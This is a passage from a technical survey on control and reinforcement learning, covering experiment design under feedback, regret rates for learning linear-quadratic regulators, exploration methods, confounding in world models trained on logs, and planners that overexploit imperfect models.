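With a limit of 2 on the variance of the state, the best experiment uses k = 1.8 and a probing signal of variance 4, and it reaches a standard error of 0.05 for b in 100 steps. An open-loop experiment cannot meet this limit, because the state has a variance of 5.3 even with no action. With a limit of 6, an open-loop experiment is possible. Its best signal flips sign at every step, and the experiment needs about 46% more data than the closed-loop one to reach the same determinant. With a limit of 8, the difference is only about 4%, so feedback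 matters most when the limit is tight.

Gustavsson and colleagues found that alternating between two gains can do equally well. When the variance of the outcome is limited to 2, the gains are 0.39 and 3.21, each used half the time. When they limited the variance of the action instead, and the disturbance was white noise, an open-loop experiment did as well as one with feedback.

These designs require knowledge the experimenter lacks, since finding the minimum-variance policy is nearly the same task as identifying the system. Gustavsson and colleagues therefore proposed, as a rule of thumb, reducing the variance of the outcome as far as current knowledge allows, then adding a perturbation until the variance reaches the limit. They suggested finding the variance-reducing policy with a self-tuning regulator, which is sensible because such a regulator can find the right gain even when its model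 is wrong.

Later work generalized the case for feedback. *Virtual Closed Loop Identification*, by Agüero, Goodwin and Van den Hof, reports a 2007 proof by the first two that the best experiment is necessarily closed-loop for a general class of systems with limited output power. In 2006 Xavier Bombois and colleagues reversed the design problem with *least-costly identification*. The engineer first works out how accurate the model must be for the new controller to perform well, then looks for the probing signal that achieves this accuracy with the least disturbance to normal operation. In the running example, white noise is already the least disruptive signal for learning b. In larger systems, the engineer can often reduce the disturbance by concentrating the signal at the frequencies that matter for the controller.

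### Why the total cost grows as √T

An agent that keeps learning while it works can start with a high probing variance and reduce it as the estimate improves. *Regret* measures how well this works as the total extra cost over T steps compared with using the best policy from the start.

Suppose the probing variance is c/√t at step t. After t steps the agent has collected about 2c√t units of information about b, so the expected squared error is 1/(2c√t). Adding up the two kinds of cost over T steps gives

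- 1.53 × 2c√T for the probing, and
- 1.56 × √T/c for the remaining errors in b.

The sum is smallest at c = 0.71, where the two terms are equal and the regret is about 4.4√T. A faster or slower reduction makes one of the terms grow faster than √T, as the table shows.

| Probing variance at step t | Cost of probing | Cost of errors in b | Total after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 T | 16 log T | about 153,000 |
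| 0.71/√t | 2.2√T | 2.2√T | about 4,400 |
| 1/t | 1.5 log T | about 1.6 T/log T | about 120,000 |

These figures leave out the first steps, when the errors are too large for the approximation to hold. They also leave out errors in the closed-loop factor, which shrink without any probing and add only a term proportional to log T.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that, in general, no method can make regret grow more slowly than √T. LQR is the linear-quadratic regulator, the best policy for a linear system with a quadratic cost. Other researchers had conjectured that regret could grow as slowly as log T, because the loss from a small error is quadratic, which leads to logarithmic regret in many simpler learning problems.

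The proof relies on systems that look the same under the best policy. In the running example, the systems (0.9, 0.5) and (0.962, 0.6) have the same closed-loop factor at k = 0.624, which is the best gain for the first system, but the best gain for the second is 0.693. Suppose an agent will run for 10,000 steps without knowing which system it faces. To reduce the standard error of b to 0.1, the difference between the two values of b, it must depart from k = 0.624 enough to lose about 153. If it keeps to k = 0.624, it loses about 126 when the second system is the true one. A compromise between the gains would lose something in both systems. For a longer run, the same argument applies to two systems that are closer together. If their difference shrinks as T to the power −1/4, both losses grow as √T.

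For a system with n state variables and m actions, Simchowitz and Foster found that the unavoidable regret over T time steps grows as √(m² n T), apart from logarithmic factors. A simple method achieves this rate by working in blocks, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each block, the agent refits its model and computes the best policy for it. During the block, it adds white noise whose variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the block's length. More sophisticated exploration may reduce the constant, but it can't improve the dependence on T, n or m.

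### When learning costs much less

The √T rate applies when data from normal operation doesn't show something that matters for the policy. Cassel, Cohen and Koren found two cases in which the data does show everything that matters, and proved that expected regret then grows no faster than log² T (*Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, 2020).

In the first case, the agent already knows the effect of its actions. If it knows that b = 0.5, it can work out a from the closed-loop factor, and the system's noise provides all the variation it needs. Regret in the running example is then about 3.1 log T, or 29 after 10,000 steps and 43 after a million, again excluding the start. In the second case, the agent knows a but not b, and it can work out b from the closed-loop factor. This fails if the best gain is zero, because the agent's actions then have no effect on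 the data. Cassel and colleagues proved that √T regret is unavoidable when the best gain may be very close to zero, even with one state variable and one action.

The objective matters too. An agent that only wants to minimise the variance of y needs only the ratio a/b, which it can estimate from the data even under the best policy. Vignola and colleagues show that the expected regret in this case, with a and b both unknown, is at most proportional to log² T. Adding any positive penalty on actions to the objective removes this advantage.

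*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) turns these cases into one condition for systems with costly actions. The condition, also called *controller identifiability*, holds if no change to the model can alter the best policy without also altering the closed loop under the current best policy. For an agent that starts with a model whose error is at most proportional to T to the power −1/4, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows as log T if the condition holds and as √T if it fails. The regret stays bounded if small changes in the unknown parameters have no first-order effect on the best gain.

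A little prior knowledge can be enough to meet the condition. Vignola and colleagues simulated a pole balanced on a cart, with a cost on the state but none on the force. One agent was given the pole's length but not the motor's strength. The length determines how the force divides between moving the cart and turning the pole. Over 700,000 steps, this agent's regret grew in line with the log² T bound. The regret of an agent without this information grew visibly faster.

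Free actions alone don't guarantee that regret grows slowly. Vignola and colleagues also constructed a family of systems in which regret grows at least as fast as √T whether or not actions are free. This bound settles the growth rate but is little guide to losses in practice, because its constants are so small that, with free actions, it rises above zero only after about 44 million steps.

Regret can behave in more ways when the agent observes only part of the system's state. *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) studies such systems with a fixed set of possible models. Depending on the set, the lowest achievable worst-case regret stays bounded or grows as log T, as a fractional power of T, or in proportion to T. In the last case, the average regret per step does not approach zero.

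### Optimism and random models

Noise added on a fixed schedule takes no account of what the agent still has to find out. In 1982 P. R. Kumar and Arthur Becker proposed a *cost-biased* estimator, which favours models that promise a low cost. One version chooses the model with the smallest value of

(sum of squared prediction errors) + μ × (the model's lowest possible cost per step),

where the weight μ grows slowly with the amount of data.

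This frees the agent that was stuck at k = 1 in the earlier example with two candidate models. Suppose the false model's sum of squared errors is smaller by 5. The true model predicts a cost of 2.12 and the false one 2.38, so once μ exceeds about 20, the true model's lower predicted cost outweighs its larger error. The agent then switches to k = 0.624, where the data can distinguish the two models.

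An overly optimistic model doesn't last, because the agent acts on it and the predicted results fail to appear. Kumar and Becker proved that the average cost converges to the optimum for systems with finitely many states. Campi and Kumar later extended the approach to linear systems with quadratic costs.

In 2011 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári used optimism to prove the first √T bound for linear-quadratic control. Their agent keeps a set of models that are statistically compatible with its data, and acts on the one whose best achievable cost is lowest. This leads it to explore. Suppose the agent has used the gain k = 0.624 for a long time. Every model that fits the closed loop predicts the same cost of 2.12 for this gain, but each false model predicts a lower cost for some other gain. The optimistic agent therefore tries another gain, and the change lets it identify b.

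Searching the set for the most promising model takes a lot of computation. Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid the search in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* by adding a reward for uncertainty to the cost function. The agent can then usually compute its policy with the standard equations. Their method achieves the √T rate, and they compared it with other algorithms in simulations of aircraft pitch control and a drone.

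In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws a model at random from its current belief, instead of choosing an optimistic one, and acts as if that model were true. In the running example, the sampled values of b have a standard deviation equal to the agent's uncertainty. The gain varies with b, and this variation acts as a probing signal. If the agent draws a new model at every step, a rough calculation gives a probing variance of 0.71/√t. This is the best schedule from the previous calculation, and nobody has to choose the constant. Thompson sampling is harder to use in larger systems, and Simchowitz and Foster note that it is not computationally efficient for linear-quadratic control.

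### Exploration in deep reinforcement learning

Agents that use neural networks usually explore with simpler methods than dual control, which reduces uncertainty only as far as the task requires. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025) calls their exploration strategies "somewhat ad hoc" by comparison.

The simplest method adds random noise to the actions. An *entropy bonus* has a similar effect. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and *Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Regime-Switching Stochastic Control* (2026) adds it to the reward so that the agent keeps choosing its actions at random. In the running example, suppose the agent minimises its cost minus α times the entropy of its action. If the noise is normally distributed, the agent has to minimise

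1.53 s − (α/2) log s,

which gives s = α/3.06. With α = 0.1 the probing variance is 0.033 and the extra cost 0.05 per step. The agent pays this however well it already knows b. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T unless the designer reduces α over time, and 2.2/√t would reproduce the best schedule.

*Curiosity* methods reward the agent for finding things it can't yet predict. If the reward is the prediction error, the agent can get it from noise. In the running example, the mean squared error never falls below 1, even for a perfect model. If the noise were stronger in some states, the agent would have a reason to keep visiting them, although it would learn nothing there. A reward for uncertainty about the model, like the one Bartos and colleagues use, declines as the agent learns.

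Random noise works well in linear systems because the response to small actions determines the response to large ones. It can fail in environments that require a particular sequence of actions. In a maze where an agent has to choose correctly between left and right 20 times in a row, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. Simchowitz and Foster point out that random exploration can take exponentially long in general reinforcement learning. Optimism and some forms of curiosity can do better because they lead the agent to plan a route to a place it knows little about. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* notes that model predictive control, in which the agent plans several steps ahead and replans after each step, can also produce coordinated sequences of exploratory actions.

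Noise around the current policy also leaves distant actions untested. At s = 0.01 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the agent will practically never try an action that differs by 1 from its policy's choice. A linear model can extrapolate to that action, but a neural network fitted to the same data could predict almost anything for it. If the agent later adopts a very different policy, it will rely on these untested predictions.

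### Probing within safety limits

A safety limit on the size of the departures also limits how fast the agent can learn. To estimate b with a standard error of 0.05, the sum of the squared departures must reach 400. If their mean square may not exceed 0.01, this takes at least 40,000 steps with any exploration method. The agent can still choose when to probe, and stop once its estimate is precise enough.

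*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit policy that controls a system while learning about it, assuming a known matrix A, a single action and an unknown vector B within given bounds. Rantzer focuses on B because an agent can learn A without acting but has to act to learn B. The policy keeps the expected total cost below a fixed multiple of the sum of squared disturbances for every allowed B, even while the agent is learning. It is an ordinary certainty-equivalent policy when the data are sufficient, and adds a random term to the action when they aren't.

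Rantzer simulated an unstable system in which even the sign of the action's effect was unknown. No fixed linear policy can stabilise such a system for both signs. The simulation started in a region where exploration wasn't worthwhile, and the controller did nothing for three steps. It then randomised its action for one step, learned B quickly and controlled the system normally. This behaviour is close to what Feldbaum had in mind, but the explicit solution doesn't yet cover several actions or an unknown A.

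A less exact approach is to plan only one step ahead. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) does this for systems whose best operating point is unknown. The controller minimises the expected squared distance between the next output and that point. This expected value is the squared distance to the estimated best point plus the variance of that estimate. Suppose one action would bring the output within 1.0 of the estimated point and leave a variance of 2, for a total of 3. Another would bring it only within 1.2 but leave a variance of 1, for a total of 2.44. The controller chooses the second action because the drop in variance outweighs the increase in squared distance. The designer doesn't have to set a separate weight for exploration.

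Many of the regret guarantees depend on a different kind of safety measure. The methods of Simchowitz and Foster, Cassel and colleagues, and Vignola and colleagues all start from a policy known to stabilise the system. The last two also return to that policy permanently if the state or the gain becomes too large. Without this fallback, a rare bad estimate could destabilise the system and cause a loss large enough to dominate the expected regret. In their cart-pole simulations, Vignola and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and no run reached them, so those experiments didn't test the fallback.

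## World models in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a simulator of their environment and then plan or practise inside it, because trial and error on a real robot is slow and can damage the robot. The training data usually come from earlier versions of the agent, a hand-written controller or people, all of which chose their actions for some reason. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives two conditions under which such data show what would happen if the agent itself picked an action. The recorded history must account for everything that influenced both the actions and the outcomes, and the data must cover the actions the agent will consider. An incomplete record can bias the model's predictions even for very common actions, while poor coverage makes its predictions for rare actions unreliable.

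### When the policy knew more than the log

Anderson and Gevers's theorem left out the operator who sees a gust coming and steers against it before it hits. Suppose a drone pilot does this. Let c be the push of the gust, u the pilot's correction and y the resulting drift:

y = 0.5 u + c + e

u = −c + r

The gust c and the remaining disturbance e each have variance 1, and the random variation in the steering, r, has variance s. The log contains u and y but not c. The least-squares estimate then converges to 0.5 − 1/(1 + s).

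| Variance of the probing signal, s | Estimated effect of the action (true value 0.5) | Mean squared error of this estimate's predictions | Mean squared error using the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Without probing, each correction offsets only half of the gust, so the drone drifts opposite to the correction. An analyst who did not know about the gusts would conclude that the controls work in reverse.

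Testing the model on other flights by the same pilot would favor the biased estimate over the true effect, as the last two columns show. The pilot's correction is evidence about the gust, and the biased estimate uses that evidence to predict these flights more accurately. But the estimate is wrong for an autopilot that can't see gusts. If such an autopilot sets u = 2, the model from the top row predicts an average drift of −1, but the actual average is +1.

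If the log includes c and the model uses it, the bias vanishes because the rest of the disturbance is unrelated to the action. The direct method is consistent with white noise for the same reason. The pilot's steering must still vary for reasons other than c. At s = 0 the action is exactly −c, so no regression can separate their effects.

An engineer who can't record c can record the intended action instead. The pilot intends m = −c, so y = 0.5 u − m + e, and regressing y on u and m gives 0.5. This works because the gust affects the action only through the intention. To record the intention, an agent that adds exploration noise to its policy's output only needs to store that output before adding the noise.

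Imperfect measurements of the missing context can also help. Suppose s = 1 and the log has two wind readings, each equal to c plus an independent error of variance 1. Adding one reading to the regression raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.17. If the analyst also uses the second reading as an instrument for the first, the estimate converges to 0.5. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxy variables to recover expected rewards when the log lacks the context. The method requires certain relations between the proxies to be invertible, and the wind example has a similar requirement, which fails at s = 0. The proxies correct only the rewards, and the transition model still averages over the behaviour of the policy that produced the data.

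A complete log does not prevent confounding if the model ignores part of it. Predicting every pixel of a future image takes a lot of computation, so designers often build partial models that predict only some of what the agent will observe. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the observations a partial model leaves out can confound it and lead to wrong plans. They also constructed partial models that provably avoid this without predicting the full observation. In the drone example, a model that predicts drift from the control inputs alone still gives −0.5, even if a camera filmed the trees bending before each gust.

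### Demonstrations and video

Researchers who train agents on demonstrations usually assume that the demonstrator had the same sensors as the agent. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that this is often false, for instance when the demonstrator worked in a controlled environment with better sensors. A person who guides a robot's hand feels the object's weight and sees the whole table. If the log holds only the joint angles and the view from one camera, the person's extra knowledge corresponds to c.

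According to Yu and colleagues, the record is good enough in fully instrumented simulators and in many tabletop robot set-ups, where the log contains all the information the controller had. The record is much worse for world models trained on videos of people. Nobody recorded the actions, so a second model has to infer them from the images, which don't show everything the person knew. Resetting the scene and trying again doesn't solve the problem, because the inferred action may differ from what the person did.

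Errors in the inferred actions cause bias even when no context is missing. If random errors have the same variance as the actions, least squares estimates half the true effect, for example 0.25 instead of 0.5. An estimate of an action's effect therefore depends on every model used to produce it.

*Latent action models* don't need action labels. They compress the change from one video frame to the next into a few numbers, which they treat as the action. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a linear version and related it to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The main danger is therefore that the model encodes the largest changes in the video instead of the agent's actions. If a hand moves with variance 1 while a tree outside the window sways with variance 4, a model with room for one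 number will encode the tree's motion. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes two existing remedies, which guide the learning with a small set of true action labels or with optical flow, the apparent motion of points in the image. Zhang and colleagues' analysis also supports cleaning the data and training the model to predict known actions.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

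A sequence model trained on an expert's behaviour learns to predict both the expert's actions and their results. Turning such a model into an agent by letting it carry out the actions it predicts can go wrong, as *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows with an example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert is told which is which and always opens the box with the prize.

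A model trained on the expert's choices without knowing where the prize was will learn two things. The expert opens each box half the time, and the expert always finds the prize. Both are true. Now the agent samples an action from the model and opens box 1. Since the expert only ever opened box 1 when the prize was in it, conditioning on the action gives

P(prize in box 1 | opens box 1) = 1,

and the agent is certain of success. But the agent chose at random, so its choice says nothing about the boxes. Treating the action as an *intervention*, which means deleting the link from the prize's position to the choice, leaves the original belief unchanged:

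P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call this mistaken certainty a *self-delusion*. It becomes more harmful over a sequence of actions, because each action influences the next. They simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1.

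Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If the agent conditions on its own pull, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the loss divides them by 0.75/0.25 = 3. The odds double, and the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33% despite the loss. Each further losing pull would double the odds again, so the agent could become convinced that an arm is the best even if it loses every time. If the agent instead treats the pull as an intervention, only the loss changes the odds, and the probability falls to about 8%.

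The agent settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-pull runs with conditioning, but found the best arm in all three runs with interventions. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the odds calculation explains the pattern. Choosing each action from the corrected beliefs is equivalent to Thompson sampling.

The delusion disappears if the agent can observe whatever the expert knew before acting, since conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction. It also disappears if no hidden factor influenced both the expert's actions and the outcomes. The effect is small if later observations clearly reveal the hidden factor. For example, a driving agent whose camera shows the road signs has little to infer from its own steering. The observations may be much less informative when a language model conditions on its own text.

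Most control and reinforcement-learning methods avoid the delusion by treating the action as an input to the model instead of a random event to explain. They update beliefs using only the probability of the outcome given the action. This doesn't correct a model whose estimates of the action's effects are already biased by gusts missing from the pilot's data.

Ortega and colleagues correct sequence models by training them on their own actions with an expert present. The agent chooses an action and continues from it, while the expert reveals the best action, and training moves the agent's prediction towards the expert's choice. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the agent opens box 2 where the demonstrator opened box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The agent can't switch to a recording that begins with box 2, because the prize may have been elsewhere when that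 recording was made. More recordings don't solve this problem, so Ortega and colleagues conclude that the designer has to add assumptions about the hidden factor.

### When the log contains too few actions

If the log is complete but the policy nearly always took the same action in the same situation, a neural network can predict the next state well without using the action. The model (0.4, 0), which fits the running example at k = 1, does this. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the same problem in Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. When the agent in the training data was far from the block, it usually moved towards it, and a model trained on these data responded less to the supplied action in those situations.

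Nam and colleagues then gave the model a new task, Avoid-T, in which the agent must stay away from the block. Every position and action, taken separately, lay within the range of the training data, but many of the combinations were rare. The model failed even though moving around an empty area is simpler than pushing a block. The researchers built eight such variants of four standard tasks and found failures in several kinds of world model. Performance also dropped for models that received the true positions instead of images, so errors in processing images can't fully explain the failures.

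### Training on the states the new policy visits

A model can also be accurate on its training data and fail because the policy optimised against it visits states that are rare in that data. Suppose one step in every 2,000 in a delivery robot's log is on a frozen pond. The model treats ice like pavement but is otherwise perfect, so it is wrong on only 0.05% of logged steps. A planner that uses this model finds a shortcut across the pond, and the robot now spends 30% of its steps on the ice, which makes the model's error rate 600 times higher than it was on the log.

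Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem without assuming that the true system is among the candidate models, which is what "agnostic" means here. They first considered the usual *batch* method, which collects exploration data, fits a model once and optimises a policy π̂ for it. Compared with any other policy π′, the total discounted cost J satisfies

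J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] H ε.

In this bound:

- ε is the model's average error on the exploration data, measured as the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state;
- ε_oc is how much worse π̂ is than π′ inside the model, which is zero or less if the optimiser did its job;
- c(π) is the largest factor by which π visits any state and action more often than the exploration data do;
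- H = γ C / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and C the range of possible costs per step.

The robot example shows how weak the bound can be. Let each step cost between 0 and 1 and let γ be 0.99, so that the total cost is at most 100 and H is 9,900. The distance between two distributions is at most 2, and the model's error reaches this maximum on one step in 2,000, so ε is 0.001. If both factors c were 1, the last term of the bound would be 9.9. With c(π̂) = 600, it is almost 3,000, so the bound guarantees nothing about a total cost that cannot exceed 100.

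The factor c(π′) is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee matching a policy that visits states and actions the data don't cover. The factor c(π̂) is worse, because nobody knows π̂ when collecting the data, and optimisation tends to make c(π̂) large. Optimisation favours policies with low predicted costs, and the model may badly underestimate costs where data are scarce. Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound is tight, so a better proof can't remove c(π̂). Exploring all states and actions equally limits c(π̂), but the limit grows with the number of states and actions.

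Their own algorithm adapts DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, a method from imitation learning:

1. Compute the best policy for the current model.
2. Collect a new batch of data, half from the exploration distribution and half by running the current policy on the real system.
3. Add the batch to all earlier data and refit the model.
4. Repeat, and at the end keep the policy that performed best.

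The states that each policy visits now make up half of a batch, so its error on those states is at most twice its average error on the batch. This removes c(π̂) from the guarantee, which becomes

J(best policy) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + c(π′) H (ε_model + ε_regret).

ε_oc is an average over the rounds. ε_model is the lowest average error any single model in the class could achieve on all the data collected. ε_regret is the extra error from having to choose each model before seeing the next batch, and it approaches zero as the number of rounds grows for a large family of learning methods. The algorithm therefore either finds a good policy or shows that no model in the class fits the data and the engineer needs a better class, whereas the batch method can fail without any such sign.

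The equal split matters because a model could fit the current policy's data well and the exploration data poorly if exploration data became a small fraction of the total. This is how the false model (1.45, 1.05) survives in the running example at k = 1. If half of the data came from periods without control, the false model's mean squared error on that half would be about 2.6, compared with 1 for the true system, and refitting would reject it.

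Mixing in data from another policy doesn't fix a log with missing context. Suppose half of the drone data come from the pilot at s = 0 and half from an autopilot whose actions have the same variance but are unrelated to the gusts. The estimated effect of the action is −0.5 from the pilot's data alone, 0.5 from the autopilot's, and 0 from both together. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee doesn't cover this case because they assume that the next state depends only on the recorded state and action. Expert demonstrations are a natural source of exploration data, but they are suitable only if the expert saw no more than the log contains.

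### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In the first task, the helicopter had to hover in strong random winds. They tried three sources of exploration data: small random variations around the desired path, an expert controller, and the expert with noise added to its controls. Each round added 100 transitions, and the runs lasted 50 rounds. In a version where the controls took effect one step late, the runs lasted 100 rounds. The linear model class could not represent this delay.

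DAgger reached a good policy with all three sources in both versions of the task, and did so faster than the batch method, which succeeded with only one source in each version. DAgger's policy eventually flew the helicopter better than the expert, whose controller came from a linear approximation of the true system at the hover point. The wind kept pushing the helicopter away from that point, and DAgger fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter visited.

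An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used the expert's data only in the first round. Its performance improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further exploration data.

The second task was a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis four times with its nose pointing inwards. With 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds, DAgger again did well with every source and the batch method didn't. All results are averages over 20 repetitions in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. On a real helicopter, having to fly each unfinished policy would be the main obstacle.

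### Planners that exploit the model's errors

A planner that picks the best-looking plan tends to pick one whose predicted value is too high, even when the model's errors are random. Suppose all the plans would do equally well in reality, and the model's error on each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans looks about 1.5 better than it is, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The overestimate grows with the number of plans compared, even though the model's accuracy stays the same.

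In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared a world model's predictions with actual results in a maze that a simulated four-legged robot navigates from images. They kept the model fixed and used a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. They then executed the plans from each of 720 saved situations. The first 10 adjustments reduced the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. By 90 adjustments it had risen slightly to 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The gap between predicted and actual error grew from 8.6 to 16.7 during the search.

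The same model was much better at judging plans that the planner hadn't optimised. Its ranking of action sequences from the training data had a correlation of 0.41 with their actual ranking. For the results of eight separate searches, the correlation was −0.03, no better than chance. This drop may be partly because the searches had already discarded every plan with a poor predicted score, leaving little to rank. But the gap between prediction and reality was also far larger for the searched plans, at 17.4 compared with 1.9 for the recorded actions. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to propose plans like those in the data and used the world model only to choose among them. Choosing from 100 proposals gave an actual error of 20.2, lower than any amount of gradient search achieved.

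An inaccurate reward model can make a planner fail even if the dynamics are right. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tests a planner that has a perfect simulator but a reward model learned from preference labels, some given by people and some generated by a program. The planner draws 256 variations on an imitated policy's plan and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Making it favour high scores more strongly cut the true return by up to 76%, while the reward model still matched 75–97% of held-out labels. With labels from people, a robot arm that was supposed to open a drawer failed in all 20 runs when the planner strongly favoured high scores, whereas the imitated policy alone opened it in 10 out of 10. Bakshi and Bose found a similar effect with a learned dynamics model.

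They also proved how much a planner can safely trust its scores. If the scoring error has a standard deviation of σ across the plans, the true gain from searching is at least

predicted gain − σ s,

where s measures how unevenly the planner weights the plans. Averaging the best quarter of the 256 plans gives s = 1.7, and picking the single best gives s = 16. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the predicted gains are about 1.3 and 2.8. The gentle search is therefore certain to help as long as σ is below about 0.73, but the hard search only if σ is below about 0.18. These are worst cases, in which the errors favour exactly the plans that the planner selects. A planner that follows the optimal version of this rule, with σ estimated from 100 ranked pairs of plans, kept 86–94% of the imitated policy's return on two robot-arm tasks. Labelling the planner's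 own trajectories helped most of all, which fits Ross and Bagnell's argument.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. The paper proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable in finite decision problems when the set of possible policies is large. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where all policies perform equally well.

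The result doesn't show how much an agent loses. In the running example, the slightly wrong model (0.95, 0.5) is exploitable in this sense because it ranks a gain of 0.70 above the true optimum of 0.624, but the mistake raises the real cost by only 0.6%. The paper's weaker definition, which allows some tolerance, is more useful in practice and gives a planning horizon within which exploitation can't exceed the tolerance.

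Some planners show little sign of exploitation. In tests of *Dream-MPC* (2026), which also improves its actions by gradient search, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on one balancing task. Its short planning horizon and replanning at every step probably helped. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares its main gradient-based planner with others that sample their plans. All of them overestimated returns, by between 2.05 and 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps and between 2.41 and 2.56 with 30, and the main gradient-based planner did no worse than those that sample. Gradient search itself therefore doesn't seem to be the problem. How far a planner moves from its data and how many steps it looks ahead seem to matter more.

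The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists common safeguards, including short simulated runs, groups of models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, and deliberately pessimistic objectives. The optimistic models used in adaptive control suit an agent that can test them and refit. An agent learning from a fixed log can't correct its model this way, so it has reason to distrust any predicted outcome that looks unusually good.

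### Testing a world model

Evaluators of world models use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" in their own way. In *open-loop evaluation*, the model predicts from a real history. In *closed-loop evaluation*, a policy acts on the model's own predictions, which become the input for the next step. Yu and colleagues observe that many models do well in open-loop evaluation but much worse in closed-loop evaluation.

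Small errors can build up in this way. In the running example without control, a model that uses 0.95 instead of 0.9 has a one-step mean squared error only 1.3% higher than that of a perfect model. But when the model runs on its own output, the states it produces have a variance of 10.3, almost twice the true 5.3.

A closed-loop test with the policy that produced the log can't distinguish between models that differ only under other policies. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend returning the real system to the same state several times, trying a different action each time, and comparing the results with the model's predictions. They also recommend checking whether the model ranks policies in the right order and measuring how far a policy optimised inside the model falls short of its predicted return. In their survey, they found that recent work on video-based world models rarely reports tests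 of intervention or exploitation. Many papers rely on how realistic the generated video looks, which is weak evidence about the effects of actions. For example, a model could generate a realistic video of a robot picking up a cup even if it would generate the same video for any command.

The planner may also cause a failed test. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve using only that model and a given amount of computation, and counts the remaining failures as search error. In Liu and colleagues' maze, three restarts of one planner with the same model solved 34, 40 and 34 of 50 tasks, but for 46 of the tasks, at least one restart succeeded. Much of the failure in a typical run therefore came from the search.

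### Exciting a frozen walking policy

In *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, Li (2026) fitted a model of how simulated walking robots respond to commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate while a fixed, trained policy controls their legs. Li replaced the usual commands with ones drawn from the whole permitted range and kept all the data, including stumbles and slips. The model describes the robot and its policy together, so the experiment resembles the first step of the indirect method. The second step, removing the policy's contribution, is unnecessary because the same policy will be running when the model is used.

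For the four-legged robot Go2, about 25,000 short recordings were enough to predict forward and sideways movement with an R² of 0.94. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. With a quarter of the data, R² was still 0.92 for movement but fell from 0.75 to 0.62 for the effort of walking. When Li trained the model only on selected high-quality segments, R² for sideways movement was −1.9, far worse than predicting the average, because the selection had removed the poor performances most needed for training.

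Even the good model helped little in choosing commands. An ideal selector that could try every command from the same state would have saved 5.2% of the mechanical work in a first test. A learned selector saved only 0.55% more than issuing the same mix of commands at random. Its error in estimating the differences between commands was 11.6%, which was larger than the differences.

Most of what the model predicts is common to all commands, so a controller can choose poorly even when the model's R² is high. In a separate comparison, multiplying every command by 0.9 used less energy for a given weight and distance than the controller that relied on the model. In larger follow-up tests on two robots, no learned selector met Li's criteria for deployment.

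### Three errors in an oscillator

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, separates three ways in which a neural network can fail in a control loop. *Identification error* arises while learning from closed-loop data. *Action error* is the extra loss when the deployed network moves the system into states unlike those in its training data. *Tracking error* is the remaining error while the network keeps learning during operation. Lippi studied them on a simulated joint,

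x(k+1) = 1.05 x(k) + 0.15 x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k),

where x is the joint's angle, u the control input and w random noise.

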